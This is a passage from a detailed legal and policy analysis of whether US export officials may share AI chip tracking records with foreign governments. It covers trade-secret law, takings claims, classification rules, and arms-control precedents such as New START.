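The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official loses their job. According to an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page, *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove, among other things, that the defendant was a federal officer or employee and disclosed confidential information. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), the Fifth Circuit held that the defendant must also have known the information was confidential. Prosecutions are rare. TRAC, a group that compiles federal court data, listed two in fiscal year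 2026 as of about August on its page *Disclosure of confidential information generally*.

A BIS employee who follows written instructions from the department's lawyers is very unlikely to be the third. The Act matters mainly because those lawyers have to approve the instructions and will not readily approve a release they think is a crime.

### What counts as "authorized by law"

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*. Chrysler sold vehicles to the government and had to file reports on its hiring of women and minorities. In 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency told Chrysler that outsiders had asked for some of these reports and that the agency would release them. Labor Department regulations allowed release when it served the public interest. Chrysler sued on the day the agency was due to release the reports.

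The government argued that the Trade Secrets Act was aimed at employees who leak and did not restrict the agency's own decisions to disclose. The justices unanimously disagreed, because on that theory anything an agency head approved would be "authorized by law", whether or not Congress had given the agency that power. They also noted that Congress had assembled the Act in 1948 from three older laws, two of which expressly bound senior officials. One of those two governed a Commerce Department bureau and had no exception for authorized disclosures.

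The government also argued that the Labor Department's regulations were themselves "law". The Court held that a regulation can be law if it affects people's rights and obligations, rests on a power that Congress gave the agency, and was issued using the procedures that Congress requires. The Labor regulations met only the first condition. Congress had been thinking about discrimination and government purchasing, not the release of business secrets, and the department had not given the public advance notice and a chance to comment. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the Act covered Chrysler's papers.

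*Chrysler* gives fairly clear answers about regulations and ministerial decisions. It says less about treaties and executive agreements, which were not at issue.

**A Senate-approved treaty** is enough if it has the force of domestic law and its terms cover the data. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that some create only international obligations until Congress passes a statute to implement them. A treaty under which each party "shall provide" listed records every month could plausibly take effect without a statute. If the parties only "undertake to adopt measures" for exchanging data, Congress probably has to act first. The Senate can reduce the doubt by stating, when it approves the treaty, whether it understands the treaty to need a statute.

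**An executive agreement** is an international agreement that the president makes without a two-thirds vote of the Senate. If Congress approves it by statute, that statute can supply the authorization. One that rests only on the president's own powers is much riskier. The Supreme Court has upheld some of these, as in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), but mainly where they settled claims between countries and Congress had long accepted the practice. The Labor Department regulations in *Chrysler* also rested on a presidential order, and the justices still looked for a grant of power from Congress. The president has more independent authority over diplomacy than over contractors' hiring, but Congress has legislated heavily on trade secrets and foreign commerce.

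**A regulation** from Commerce would need support in a statute. Huizenga's June draft would let Commerce demand chip data and keep a record of it, but the *Chrysler* Court refused to treat a power to collect information as a power to disclose it. The statute need not be specific, but a court must be able to reasonably conclude that Congress contemplated the regulation. A regulation on checking serial numbers with allied customs officers could probably meet that standard, because ECRA calls for coordination with other countries' export controls. A regulation that gave usage records to a rival would be difficult to defend.

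The procedural defect in *Chrysler* would matter less for BIS because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts functions under ECRA from the usual notice-and-comment requirements. However, the June draft would separately require Commerce to publish proposed regulations and consult the public. If the State Department wrote the sharing rule, it might rely on the foreign affairs exemption. In 2025 it declared that all agency efforts to control international trade fall within that exemption, but trade lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to make the final decision.

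A decision to share the data needs a statute behind it, even if the Commerce Secretary signs it. Section 1761(h) probably provides that authority through the national-interest determination. A company could object that the determination only lifts the ban in section 1761(h) and leaves the Trade Secrets Act in place. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about FOIA, holding that its exemptions leave information outside that law but do not authorize anyone to release it. But section 1761(h) names an official and gives a standard for release, so it looks much more like a grant of authority. No court has decided the question. BIS therefore has a second reason to get a determination, which should also cite the Trade Secrets Act.

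### Whether a company could stop the handover

The *Chrysler* Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself. They can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, because a disclosure that violates the Trade Secrets Act is "not in accordance with law". But ECRA's exemption from judicial review largely prevents such suits too.

The exemption covers only functions "exercised under" ECRA, and the June draft would extend it to the chip program. If Congress instead authorized sharing in a separate law carrying out a treaty, and left out the exemption, a company might be able to challenge a handover in court, much as Chrysler did.

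A company also has to know about the handover in time to challenge it. Chrysler could sue only because the agency had warned it. President Reagan made such warnings standard in 1987 with Executive Order 12600, which covers FOIA requests for confidential business information. If releasing a record might cause substantial competitive harm, the agency must generally tell the submitter first, give it time to object, and explain in writing if it overrules the objection.

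None of this applies when a foreign government writes to BIS through diplomatic channels, because nobody has made a FOIA request. BIS could still notify the companies voluntarily and might obtain their consent, which would remove most of the legal difficulty. But the company that submitted the data may not be the one that needs to consent. If Operator B's software vendor supplied the chip logs, the vendor's consent may not be enough, because B also has an interest in them.

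### How FOIA treats business information

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For decades most courts asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department for each grocery store's annual food stamp sales, and a trade association fought the release.

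The association won, six to three. The majority held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, but did not decide whether the assurance is required. A chip count for each data center is much like a yearly sales figure for each store, so site records should qualify easily if the operators keep them private. Harm still matters to some extent, because since 2016 agencies have also had to show that they foresee harm from releasing a record before withholding it, unless another law forbids the release.

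Section 1761(h) already protects most chip data from public requests, so BIS would seldom need Exemption 4. The exemption still matters for foreign sharing because the D.C. Circuit held in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987) that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4 does. If that is still true after *Argus Leader*, BIS cannot avoid the Act by arguing that a disclosure would do little competitive damage. The Act would cover a site record that the operator has always kept private and that BIS promised to protect, even if the operator would lose no sales from its release.

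### When disclosure becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court applied that rule to business secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides, and had spent more than $23.6 million on that data. Congress had allowed EPA to use some of the data when it considered competitors' products, and to disclose much of it to the public.

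The justices held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them that way, as Missouri's did. Whether EPA had taken that property depended mostly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. Because the pesticide law had changed twice, the answer depended on the date of submission.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised about secrecy | Would disclosure be a taking? |
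|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about health and safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Protection for data that the company marked as trade secrets, if EPA agreed | Yes, if it broke the promise and Monsanto was not fully compensated |
| From October 1, 1978 | Protection only within stated limits | No, if EPA kept to those limits |

For the earliest data, Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. The majority replied that the Act punishes unauthorized disclosure but does not guarantee that Congress will never authorize it. Without an express promise, a company in a heavily regulated industry had to accept that the rules might change. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point, objecting in her opinion (available from the O'Connor Institute) that the majority had avoided the question of what companies knew at the time about the government's use of their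 data.

Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted data from October 1978 onward. The Court called this a voluntary exchange of data for the economic benefits of a registration, and held that it was not a taking as long as the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

Monsanto could not stop EPA from using the data even if there had been a taking. Its remedy was to sue the United States for compensation under the Tucker Act. The Supreme Court would not assume that Congress had removed that remedy without saying so. By the same reasoning, ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act should not bar compensation claims.

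### Promising secrecy first, or announcing sharing first

Suppose Congress passes a chip mandate that takes effect in December 2027 and bars Commerce from giving the data to any foreign government. In December 2032, Congress amends it to allow sharing under a new treaty. By then, daily pings of Operator B's 700 chips would have produced about 1.28 million log entries, and B's site and usage records would have accumulated too. All of this data would resemble what Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, and any of B's data that qualified as a trade secret could support a claim for compensation.

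Congress could avoid most of this by sharing only data collected after the amendment, but chips bought earlier would still be a problem. Monsanto gave EPA new data in return for new registrations, whereas an operator that bought its chips in 2028 would have to keep reporting on them in 2033 without getting anything new. The operator could argue that the government changed the terms after the chips were bought. That claim would be weaker than one about the old records, because the operator would know the new rules each time it reported. Congress could weaken it further by applying the change only to chips exported after the amendment.

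A second version of the mandate could state from the start that Commerce may share certain data with certain foreign governments. A company that exported chips on those terms would probably have no claim, because it would be in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. But the government would be protected only for the sharing it had announced. If the statute mentioned country totals for allies and Commerce later sent usage records to a rival, the company could fairly say it had no warning.

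The June draft falls between these two versions. It does not mention foreign sharing, but it applies section 1761(h), so a company can see that secrecy is conditional. If Congress enacted the draft and Commerce began sharing five years later, a company's claim would be weaker than Monsanto's for 1972 to 1978.

BIS could accidentally give a company a stronger claim. If an official wanted usage records that Commerce could not demand, and promised the company in writing that no foreign government would ever see them, that letter might be the kind of express promise that Monsanto did not have for its earliest submissions.

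### How far the pesticide case applies

A confidential handover may do less damage than the use by competitors and public disclosure at issue in *Monsanto*. The majority reasoned that a trade secret loses its value as property when others can use it, and that an owner's rights end if he reveals it to people with no duty to keep it confidential. If an ally agrees to use serial numbers only to investigate smuggling, and does so, the operator still has its secret. But if the file goes to a rival government that owns a cloud company, the operator could lose its advantage even if the file never becomes public.

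The Court did not consider disclosure to foreign governments. Even the 1978 pesticide law barred EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. Monsanto therefore lost its claim over post-1978 data under a law that still protected it from some of its most dangerous competitors. The justices might not have ruled the same way on a law that gave the data directly to those companies.

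Advance notice may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. The law gave companies full warning, but the lead opinion did not accept that permission to sell cigarettes in the state was a fair exchange for this information. The Supreme Court also read *Monsanto* narrowly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government had demanded part of farmers' raisin crops. The Court held that the ability to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could offer in return.

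An export license for advanced chips looks more like a pesticide registration than permission to sell raisins. Congress has long let the government refuse exports of sensitive technology, and tracking chips is closely connected to the reason for refusing. The comparison works best for the exporter that gets the license. It is weaker for Operator C, which bought 300 chips through a reseller and may never have applied to the US government for anything.

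C would have trouble suing anyway. In *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that a foreigner with no substantial connection to the United States could not bring a takings claim over property abroad. Operator A's American parent doesn't face that obstacle and has the most chips, so it would be the most likely to bring a takings suit. It would have to prove that the disclosed data was a trade secret and what the loss was worth. That would be hard if the data was a ping from 2028, but much easier if it was the training schedule of an unreleased model.

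### Industry's case for strict secrecy

Chip companies have mostly opposed the mandate itself, and only some of their arguments apply to foreign sharing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, telling him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Whether tracking is feasible has little to do with who should see the results.

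The security argument is more relevant. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that under the original 2025 bill, hackers could exploit a tracking system to find chips in sensitive government, military and business systems, and that worries about security and privacy could push foreign customers toward Chinese suppliers. Sharing the data with foreign governments adds to both concerns, though the center was not writing about that. Every government that receives a copy gives hackers another place to steal the data from, and a customer that accepts an audit by BIS may still object to its rival's government reading the results.

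A broad power to share could leave BIS with poorer data for its own enforcement, because companies that fear disclosure can provide less. The June draft allows attestations in some cases, so an operator may prefer a signed statement to a system that logs every chip. It can also decline to volunteer usage records.

Supporters of sharing can reply that smuggling crosses borders and US agencies can't follow every shipment. Nvidia's chief executive acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that no company can stop smuggling alone, and he committed Nvidia to sharing information with the US government (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also told the hearing he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. He made no such commitment about foreign governments,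 but when an allied customs service finds a warehouse full of servers, it may be the only agency able to act.

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia is making overseas cloud companies use Fleet Intelligence for BIS audits. This also weakens the case for keeping all chip data inside companies, but it does not show that customers have agreed to let BIS pass the data on.

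The industry has the better argument about usage records and rivals. Its case against matching a few serial numbers for an ally is weak, because the ally learns little about anyone's business and honest sellers benefit when smugglers are caught. A blanket ban on foreign sharing would prevent serial-number matching along with the more sensitive disclosures.

### How the four kinds of data come out

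For the rival's request in the running example, the takings column below assumes that Congress first promised secrecy and later allowed sharing.

| Kind of data | Does the Trade Secrets Act cover it? | How strong is a takings claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Country totals | Usually not, but probably here, because Operator A has 90 percent of the chips | Weak |
| Site records | Yes, as information about operations | Moderate, and stronger for recent records |
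| Chip logs | Very probably, especially as a complete set | Weak for old entries, moderate for a recent set that shows expansion |
| Usage records | Yes | Strong if they reveal unreleased products |

BIS may be able to protect Operator A's data by reporting a regional total instead of a country total. If the region had 50,000 chips, A's 9,000 would be only 18 percent of the total, and readers could infer little about A from the figure. But a treaty partner that needs to check a declaration about one country would probably reject a regional figure.

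BIS needs authorization to share site records and chip logs, whoever receives them. If an ally were investigating a warehouse, BIS could make a determination under section 1761(h) and disclose only the entries that match the seized chips. A rival would want the full set, including the records of A's 9,000-chip facility, and BIS would have a much stronger legal basis for sharing it if a treaty or statute named those records.

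Usage records carry the greatest legal and financial risk. In the example, the companies provided them voluntarily, so BIS should first check what its officials promised in return. If the officials promised to keep the records from foreign governments, a new statute could make sharing them lawful under the Trade Secrets Act, but the United States might still owe compensation to Operator A's parent.

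## Check whether the data is or will become classified

Companies will usually send chip data to BIS unclassified, and most of it can stay that way. Classification becomes likely once officials combine the data with intelligence, or with other records in a way that exposes a weakness. Once the data is classified, nobody may give it to another government without a foreign disclosure decision, which officially permits the release of specific classified information to a specific foreign government. An ally that has a security agreement with the United States can often get one. For a rival without an agreement, the decision would probably have to come from the most senior US officials.

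### Who can classify chip data, and on what grounds

President Obama set the current classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, publishes the full text. The order was still in force in August 2026, when ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cited it as the source of the rules. It does not appear to have been amended or replaced since.

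The order sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with "original classification authority" must make the decision. The government must own, control or have produced the information, or someone must have produced it for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories. And the official must be able to describe damage to national security that an unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the information stays unclassified.

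That authority belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates, and anyone to whom they have delegated it in writing. A BIS analyst with no delegation can't classify a site record, even if it looks sensitive. But an analyst who copies or summarizes classified information must carry over its markings. An analyst who works from a classification guide must apply it, because in the guide a senior official has already decided which kinds of information are classified. By writing a guide for the chip program, Commerce could settle most cases before any foreign government asks for data.

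At least five of the eight categories could fit chip data:

- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations or infrastructure
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- US foreign relations or foreign activities
- intelligence activities, sources and methods
- information from foreign governments

The first three are broad enough to cover almost any record of American chips abroad, so in practice classification depends on whether disclosure would do damage.

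Commercial harm alone doesn't meet that test, and the order forbids classifying information to restrain competition. If a competitor learned that Operator A has 9,000 chips in one building, it would hurt A but might not harm the United States. An official could argue that the country's lead in AI is a security interest. That argument is reasonable for usage records that show when A is training a new model, but much weaker for a chip count that A's salespeople quote to customers. Classifying BIS's copy would also leave the company's copy unclassified. A's parent could keep showing the same inventory to its insurers and lenders, which makes it harder to claim that BIS's copy has to be secret.

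### How ordinary records become classified

Individually unclassified items can become classified when compiled. Under the order, the compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal.

In the running example, BIS might put the three operators into one table, with each site's address, chip count, type of location check and date of last check. The chip counts add up to 10,000, and it is hard to see what damage disclosing that total could do. But the column on location checks shows that only Operator B's 700 chips answer pings, while the other 9,300 depend on a parent company's attestation or a yearly audit. A smuggler who saw the table would know to avoid Operator B and to approach Operator C soon after its audit. The same table for forty countries would reveal the weak points in US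 enforcement, and an official could reasonably classify it.

Intelligence can change a record's classification more directly. Suppose a US agency intercepts messages suggesting that someone plans to move C's 300 chips to a military laboratory, and an analyst adds a note about this to C's site record. The note is classified because it would reveal how the agency found out. C's address and chip count are no more secret than before. The order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, where practicable, to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. But if BIS's database can mark only whole records, C's address will become classified along with the note.

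An investigation doesn't by itself make a file classified. Prosecutors want evidence they can use in open court, so the file on an ordinary smuggling case would normally be unclassified but restricted. Part of it may become classified if the case began with a confidential tip from a foreign government, because the order presumes that unauthorized disclosure of such information damages national security. The log can also reveal which chips BIS suspects, for example if BIS starts pinging 40 of B's chips every hour instead of once a day.

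A treaty would add another source of classified material. If a rival gives the United States its chip declarations in confidence, the United States has to protect them at least as well as the rival requires. Merging the declarations with BIS's record would bring those restrictions into a database that had been easy to share.

| Kind of data | Likely status when a company submits it | What could make it classified |
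|---|---|---|
| Country totals | Unclassified | A comparison with a secret estimate of smuggled chips |
| Site records | Unclassified | Intelligence notes, or a table showing where checks are weak |
| Chip logs | Unclassified | Extra checks that reveal a suspect or an informant |
| Usage records | Usually unclassified | Analysis of what an AI developer is building |

The middle column has an exception. If Operator A's facility runs secret work for the US military, records of that work may be classified from the start, because A produced them for the government.

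### Deciding whether a foreign government may see it

The order allows an agency to give another agency's classified information to a foreign government or an international organization of governments if the originating agency consents, or if a statute, the order, its directives, or the president permits it. The sending agency must also ensure that the information gets protection equivalent to what it gets inside the executive branch.

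If Commerce classified the table of location checks, it can usually decide whether to share the table. The note on Operator C belongs to the agency that intercepted the messages, so BIS would normally need that agency's consent to share it.

The most detailed procedure covers classified military information, which is information that the Defense Department originated or controls. The procedure is in the National Disclosure Policy (NDP-1), which DSCA, the Pentagon agency that runs arms sales and military aid, describes as guidance for every US department that releases such information. *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* (2024), a textbook from DSCU, the Pentagon's university for security cooperation, says officials must find both that sharing will produce a clearly defined benefit for the United States and that the recipient will protect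 the information to substantially the same degree as the US government does.

A record that BIS built from company reports is not military information, so NDP-1 would not strictly apply unless the Pentagon contributed to it. Commerce would still be wise to make both findings, because Executive Order 13526 requires equivalent protection anyway and a written finding of benefit would support the national-interest determination under section 1761(h).

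DoD's 1992 directive *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations*, which the DSCU textbook still cites, contains the working rules. The official who approves a disclosure must represent the part of the department that originated the information and must hold delegated authority for that classification level. The recipient government must vouch for the individuals who will see the information. The material must travel through government channels, and officials must record both approvals and refusals, with the reasons. Only the Secretary of Defense, the Deputy Secretary or an interagency committee can make exceptions.

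The directive also tells officials not to create a false impression that the United States is ready to share. They need approval before making any proposal that could lead to disclosure, and until they have it, they may not make even an implied commitment. Treaty negotiators would therefore break the rule if they promised records that include classified military information before getting a disclosure decision.

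A general security agreement, in which two governments set out how each will protect classified information it receives from the other, makes the second finding much easier. The usual promises resemble the three that DSCU lists for arms sales: the recipient will not pass the material to anyone else without US consent, will not use it for another purpose, and will keep it about as secure as the United States would. An agreement doesn't oblige the United States to share anything, and officials still have to decide whether to share each file or category of files.

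Markings then record the decision for everyone who handles the document. NOFORN means that no foreign government or foreign national may have it. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, means that those governments may. An official who receives a NOFORN document can't remove the marking without going back to the originating agency. An analyst who adds NOFORN out of habit therefore creates work for whoever handles the next foreign request.

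### The ally and the rival

Disclosure to a close ally is routine. U.S. Forces Japan, the American military command there, has a standing instruction that covers foreign liaison officers, staff training and disclosure programs in its subordinate units. It applies the usual test that disclosure must bring a clearly defined advantage to the United States. If Japanese customs officers found C's 300 chips in a warehouse, BIS could ask the intelligence agency to clear the note for release to Japan, or to write a version that leaves out the intercept. In many cases BIS wouldn't need the note, because it could match the serial numbers using only the unclassified chip log.

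The rival in the running example has no security agreement, so nobody has vetted its officials to a standard that Washington accepts, and it has made no promise about third countries. The treaty could supply such promises, but they would do little about the main danger, which is that the rival itself will use the information. Even if it stored the table of weak location checks securely, it could still use the table to smuggle chips.

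The benefit finding is more promising, because the United States may gain more than it loses if the rival supplies equally detailed data about its own chips. The president can then direct the disclosure even without a security agreement. If officials can accept the rival knowing something, they may find it simpler to declassify the information, or to write an unclassified version, and rely on the treaty to keep it from the public.

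The executive branch can do all of this without Congress. But even after it declassifies a company's data, BIS would still have to satisfy section 1761(h) and the Trade Secrets Act before sending the data.

### Intelligence for United Nations bodies

Section 112 of the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress added in 1996, bars giving US intelligence information to the United Nations, any affiliated organization, or their officials and employees. The president can lift the bar by certifying to Congress that procedures are in place to protect intelligence sources and methods, or waive it by certifying in writing that providing the information is in the national security interest. The president may not delegate either task.

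Section 112 covers intelligence, so it would not stop BIS from sending a UN inspectorate the three site records as the companies submitted them. It probably would cover the note on Operator C, and perhaps a country total that analysts had corrected using secret estimates of smuggling. It is harder to say whether a new AI inspectorate would be "affiliated" with the UN. A body that reports to the General Assembly and uses UN staff very likely would be, but one that a dozen governments set up under their own treaty probably would not be unless it later signed a relationship agreement with the UN. Negotiators should settle this when they design the body, because a certification that only the president can sign is poorly suited to monthly data exchanges.

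### Controlled unclassified information

Most chip data will instead be labeled controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information whose handling or distribution a law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts. Section 1761(h) and the Trade Secrets Act both impose such restrictions, so BIS will probably mark site records and chip logs as CUI when they arrive.

The CUI label itself decides very little. The DSCU textbook explains that marking a document CUI does not exempt it from FOIA, and officials must still find an exemption that fits. Foreign sharing is similar. The government-wide rule (32 CFR part 2002) lets agencies share CUI for a lawful government purpose unless a law or an authorized marking forbids it. Under the rule, agencies should seek agreements with foreign recipients and encourage them to protect the information, but agencies decide the details.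 An official who has satisfied section 1761(h) and the Trade Secrets Act should therefore have little trouble with the CUI rules.

Agencies can also put NOFORN or REL TO on unclassified information. If BIS put NOFORN on every chip log by default, an ally could not get a single serial number until someone removed the marking, even though the logs were unclassified.

### When explaining a location check is an export

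A treaty partner that receives a log of pings will want to know why it should believe them, and explaining why may require an export license. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as an export wherever it happens. DSCU's textbook lists visual inspection and oral exchange among the ways to release technology, so a conversation in Geneva or a tour of a laboratory in California can count as an export.

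Controlled technology generally means information needed to design, make, operate or repair a controlled product. Nobody could learn how to build a chip from a log entry showing that it answered within 6 milliseconds on a given day. Publicly available information is also outside the controls, and that exclusion should cover a general explanation of how signal timing works. The risk comes from sharing details of a real product, such as how the firmware stores its secret keys or how the chip detects tampering. A rival's engineers would reasonably ask about those details, because they determine whether someone could fake a reply.

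BIS can authorize the release, so this obstacle is manageable for the government. It is more serious for a company engineer who joins the delegation and reveals too much when answering a question. The delegation should agree on a technical script and get any necessary license before the meeting. If a treaty will depend on the other side inspecting the software, the negotiators need to know early whether BIS would ever license that.

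### Warhead data and the Atomic Energy Act

In the 1990s the United States tried to arrange a similar exchange of far more secret data with Russia. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects Restricted Data, which covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Congress created this category by statute, so a president could not share that data with Russia just by changing an executive order.

Before the 1990s the act allowed sharing weapons data only for mutual defense. The U.S. Code section *International cooperation* still contains those provisions, which require the recipient to be contributing substantially to mutual defense under an international arrangement with the United States. Unlike Britain, Russia could not meet that condition.

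Congress first tried a different approach. A 1992 clause, preserved in the notes to the U.S. Code, let the president release Restricted Data about the US stockpile to the public if the United States and the former Soviet states agreed to do so reciprocally. In October 1994 Congress repealed the clause and added a power to share data confidentially with another nation. (The physicist David Hafemeister, in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*, dates the change to the defense acts for fiscal 1993 and 1994, but the Code credits the October 1994 law.)

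The new power drops the mutual-defense condition and covers data necessary for four purposes, including "the verification of a treaty". The president must determine that sharing will promote the security interests of both countries and will not put them at unreasonable risk. The two governments must also conclude an agreement for cooperation, and a companion section of the U.S. Code requires the recipient to guarantee in it how it will treat the data. Officials could not avoid the need for an agreement by moving data out of the Restricted Data category, because the U.S. Code barred them from giving the removed data to another nation without one for as long as it remained defense information.

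Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin soon used this opening, announcing in May 1995 plans to regularly exchange detailed information on total warhead stockpiles and on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in weapons. Under their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1995), neither side would send the information until agreements to protect it had entered into force.

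The two countries never concluded those agreements. Hafemeister writes that Russia broke off the talks late that year and that they did not resume. At the time, Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords* reported that the two sides had made no progress on the legal agreement to protect exchanged data, and that US officials suspected recent personnel changes in Moscow were the cause. Hafemeister also cites three explanations from Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security: the Russian government had inherited a deep habit of secrecy, many US officials were just as unwilling to open their own facilities, and Washington never offered Moscow enough in return. None of these explanations involves a gap in US law, and Congress had already removed the statutory obstacle.

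Scientists in the two countries kept working on a way around the problem. An "information barrier" lets an instrument measure a secret object but shows the inspector only a limited result, such as whether the object passed a test. Hafemeister suggests that because Restricted Data never crosses the barrier, the parties may not need an agreement for cooperation. The 1991 START I treaty used a simpler version. The host country put an opaque cover over a missile's warheads, with a bulge for each one, and inspectors counted the bulges.

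The idea goes back to a US experiment in 1967–69, in which inspectors watched technicians take apart 40 real warheads and 32 fakes at four plants. Nobody tried to hide anything, and the inspectors' access would have revealed classified information. But the final report concluded that redesigned facilities and equipment could protect that information.

For chips, a barrier might be a server that reports to the treaty partner only that 9,950 of the 10,000 chips passed this month's check. The partner could then verify compliance without seeing the logs. But it would have to trust the server, which again raises the problem of explaining controlled technology to the partner's engineers.

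### New START's two audiences

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows how rivals can share data while keeping it from others. The two governments maintained a database, notified each other of changes, and inspected each other's bases to check the entries. Article VII, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), set separate rules for what either side could publish.

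| New START data | Who could publish it | Closest chip data |
|---|---|---|
| Total numbers of deployed missiles and bombers, their warheads, and launchers | Either party | Country totals |
| Map coordinates and site diagrams | Neither, unless both agreed | Site records |
| Unique identifiers of missiles and bombers | Neither, unless both agreed | Chip logs |
| Measurements from missile test flights | Each party its own; the other's only by agreement | Usage records |

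The last row is the loosest match but may be the most useful. Flight data shows how well a weapon performs, as usage records show what a data center is doing. The parties exchanged flight data by mutual agreement, for equal numbers of launches and at most five a year. A chip treaty could treat usage records the same way, with each side sharing records from a small and equal number of facilities.

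The treaty let each party publish data about its own weapons, with the exceptions in the table. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States used this permission to publish some of its own figures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation welcomed the release because it kept Russia from portraying the United States as equally responsible for the decline of arms control.

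The comparison is limited because the missiles belonged to governments, so no company could complain about trade secrets or demand compensation. It is also limited because the treaty expired in February 2026, as Lewis and Stein discuss in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026). In August, the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two governments were holding no talks on arms control. Each government still has years of the other's coordinates and identifiers. Article VII sets no duration for the duty of secrecy, so a chip treaty should state that its confidentiality rules continue to apply after the treaty ends.

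### What early classification choices cost later

The officials who set up the chip program will make most of these choices with hackers and smugglers in mind, and a foreign government may not request the data until years later. If they classify a log entry in December 2027 and can't identify an earlier date for release, the order keeps it classified until December 2037 by default. If they set a longer period, which can be up to 25 years, it could stay classified until 2052. Most operators will have scrapped the chip long before either date.

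Classification also extends to work based on classified data, so a country total that includes one classified correction is classified, as is any briefing that quotes the total. Allied customs officers without clearances can't use a classified serial number to search a warehouse, even if their government has a security agreement with the United States.

BIS can declassify its own information when the reasons for secrecy no longer apply, but someone has to find time to review it. Outsiders who request release may wait years. In August 2026, ISOO counted more than 1,200 cases pending before the government's final appeals panel for declassification. Over half were there because agencies had missed their deadlines.

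Officials have good reason to be cautious, because they can declassify a table later but can't take it back once a rival has read it. That is a good reason to protect the comparison of location checks and the intelligence notes, but a poor one for classifying what Operator C reported about its own building.

BIS can get most of the benefits of both classified and unclassified handling by keeping two systems. One would hold company submissions as they arrived, unclassified and marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI). The other would hold intelligence, comparisons across sites and anything a treaty partner supplied in confidence. The classification guide should set out this division before the first reports come in, and Congress could require the division in the first mandate statute. If BIS waited until analysts had added five years of notes, it would have to review the records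 one at a time to separate the material.

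## Check customs, statistical, privacy and foreign data laws

BIS will probably build its chip record from several sources, some with their own secrecy rules. Those rules still apply after BIS copies an export filing or a foreign customs report into the record. For most US sources, the Commerce Secretary can address the rules by adding a few lines to the national-interest determination. Foreign laws are harder to address because they can keep the data from reaching the US government at all. Sharing data that another government supplied in confidence generally requires that government's consent.

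### What the record would draw on

An inspector who counts chips in a data center needs a figure to compare the count with. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that license applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over time, not what is in the building today. If Operator A's parent had shipped 9,400 chips and later scrapped 400, the filings would still add up to 9,400.

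Data centers that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but BIS's general recordkeeping rule doesn't require such logs. Avellar and Grunewald would also check shipments against carriers' tracking data, shipping documents and warehouse receipts. They warn that tracking chips after a foreign company buys them may be impractical unless the two governments formally cooperate.

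Export filings may also miss chips shipped between foreign countries, such as from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Malaysia, because companies file them for goods that leave the United States. BIS would have to get records of those shipments from the companies or from another government.

### Export filings and the Census Bureau

The filings are called Electronic Export Information. The Census Bureau, which is also part of Commerce, uses them to produce trade statistics, and BIS and US customs use them for enforcement.

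Two secrecy rules in the census laws look relevant. The stricter one, section 9 of title 13, lets officials use census and survey responses only for statistics and lets only sworn staff see an individual response. Section 301(g) exempts export filings from "public disclosure" unless the Secretary determines that the exemption would be contrary to the national interest.

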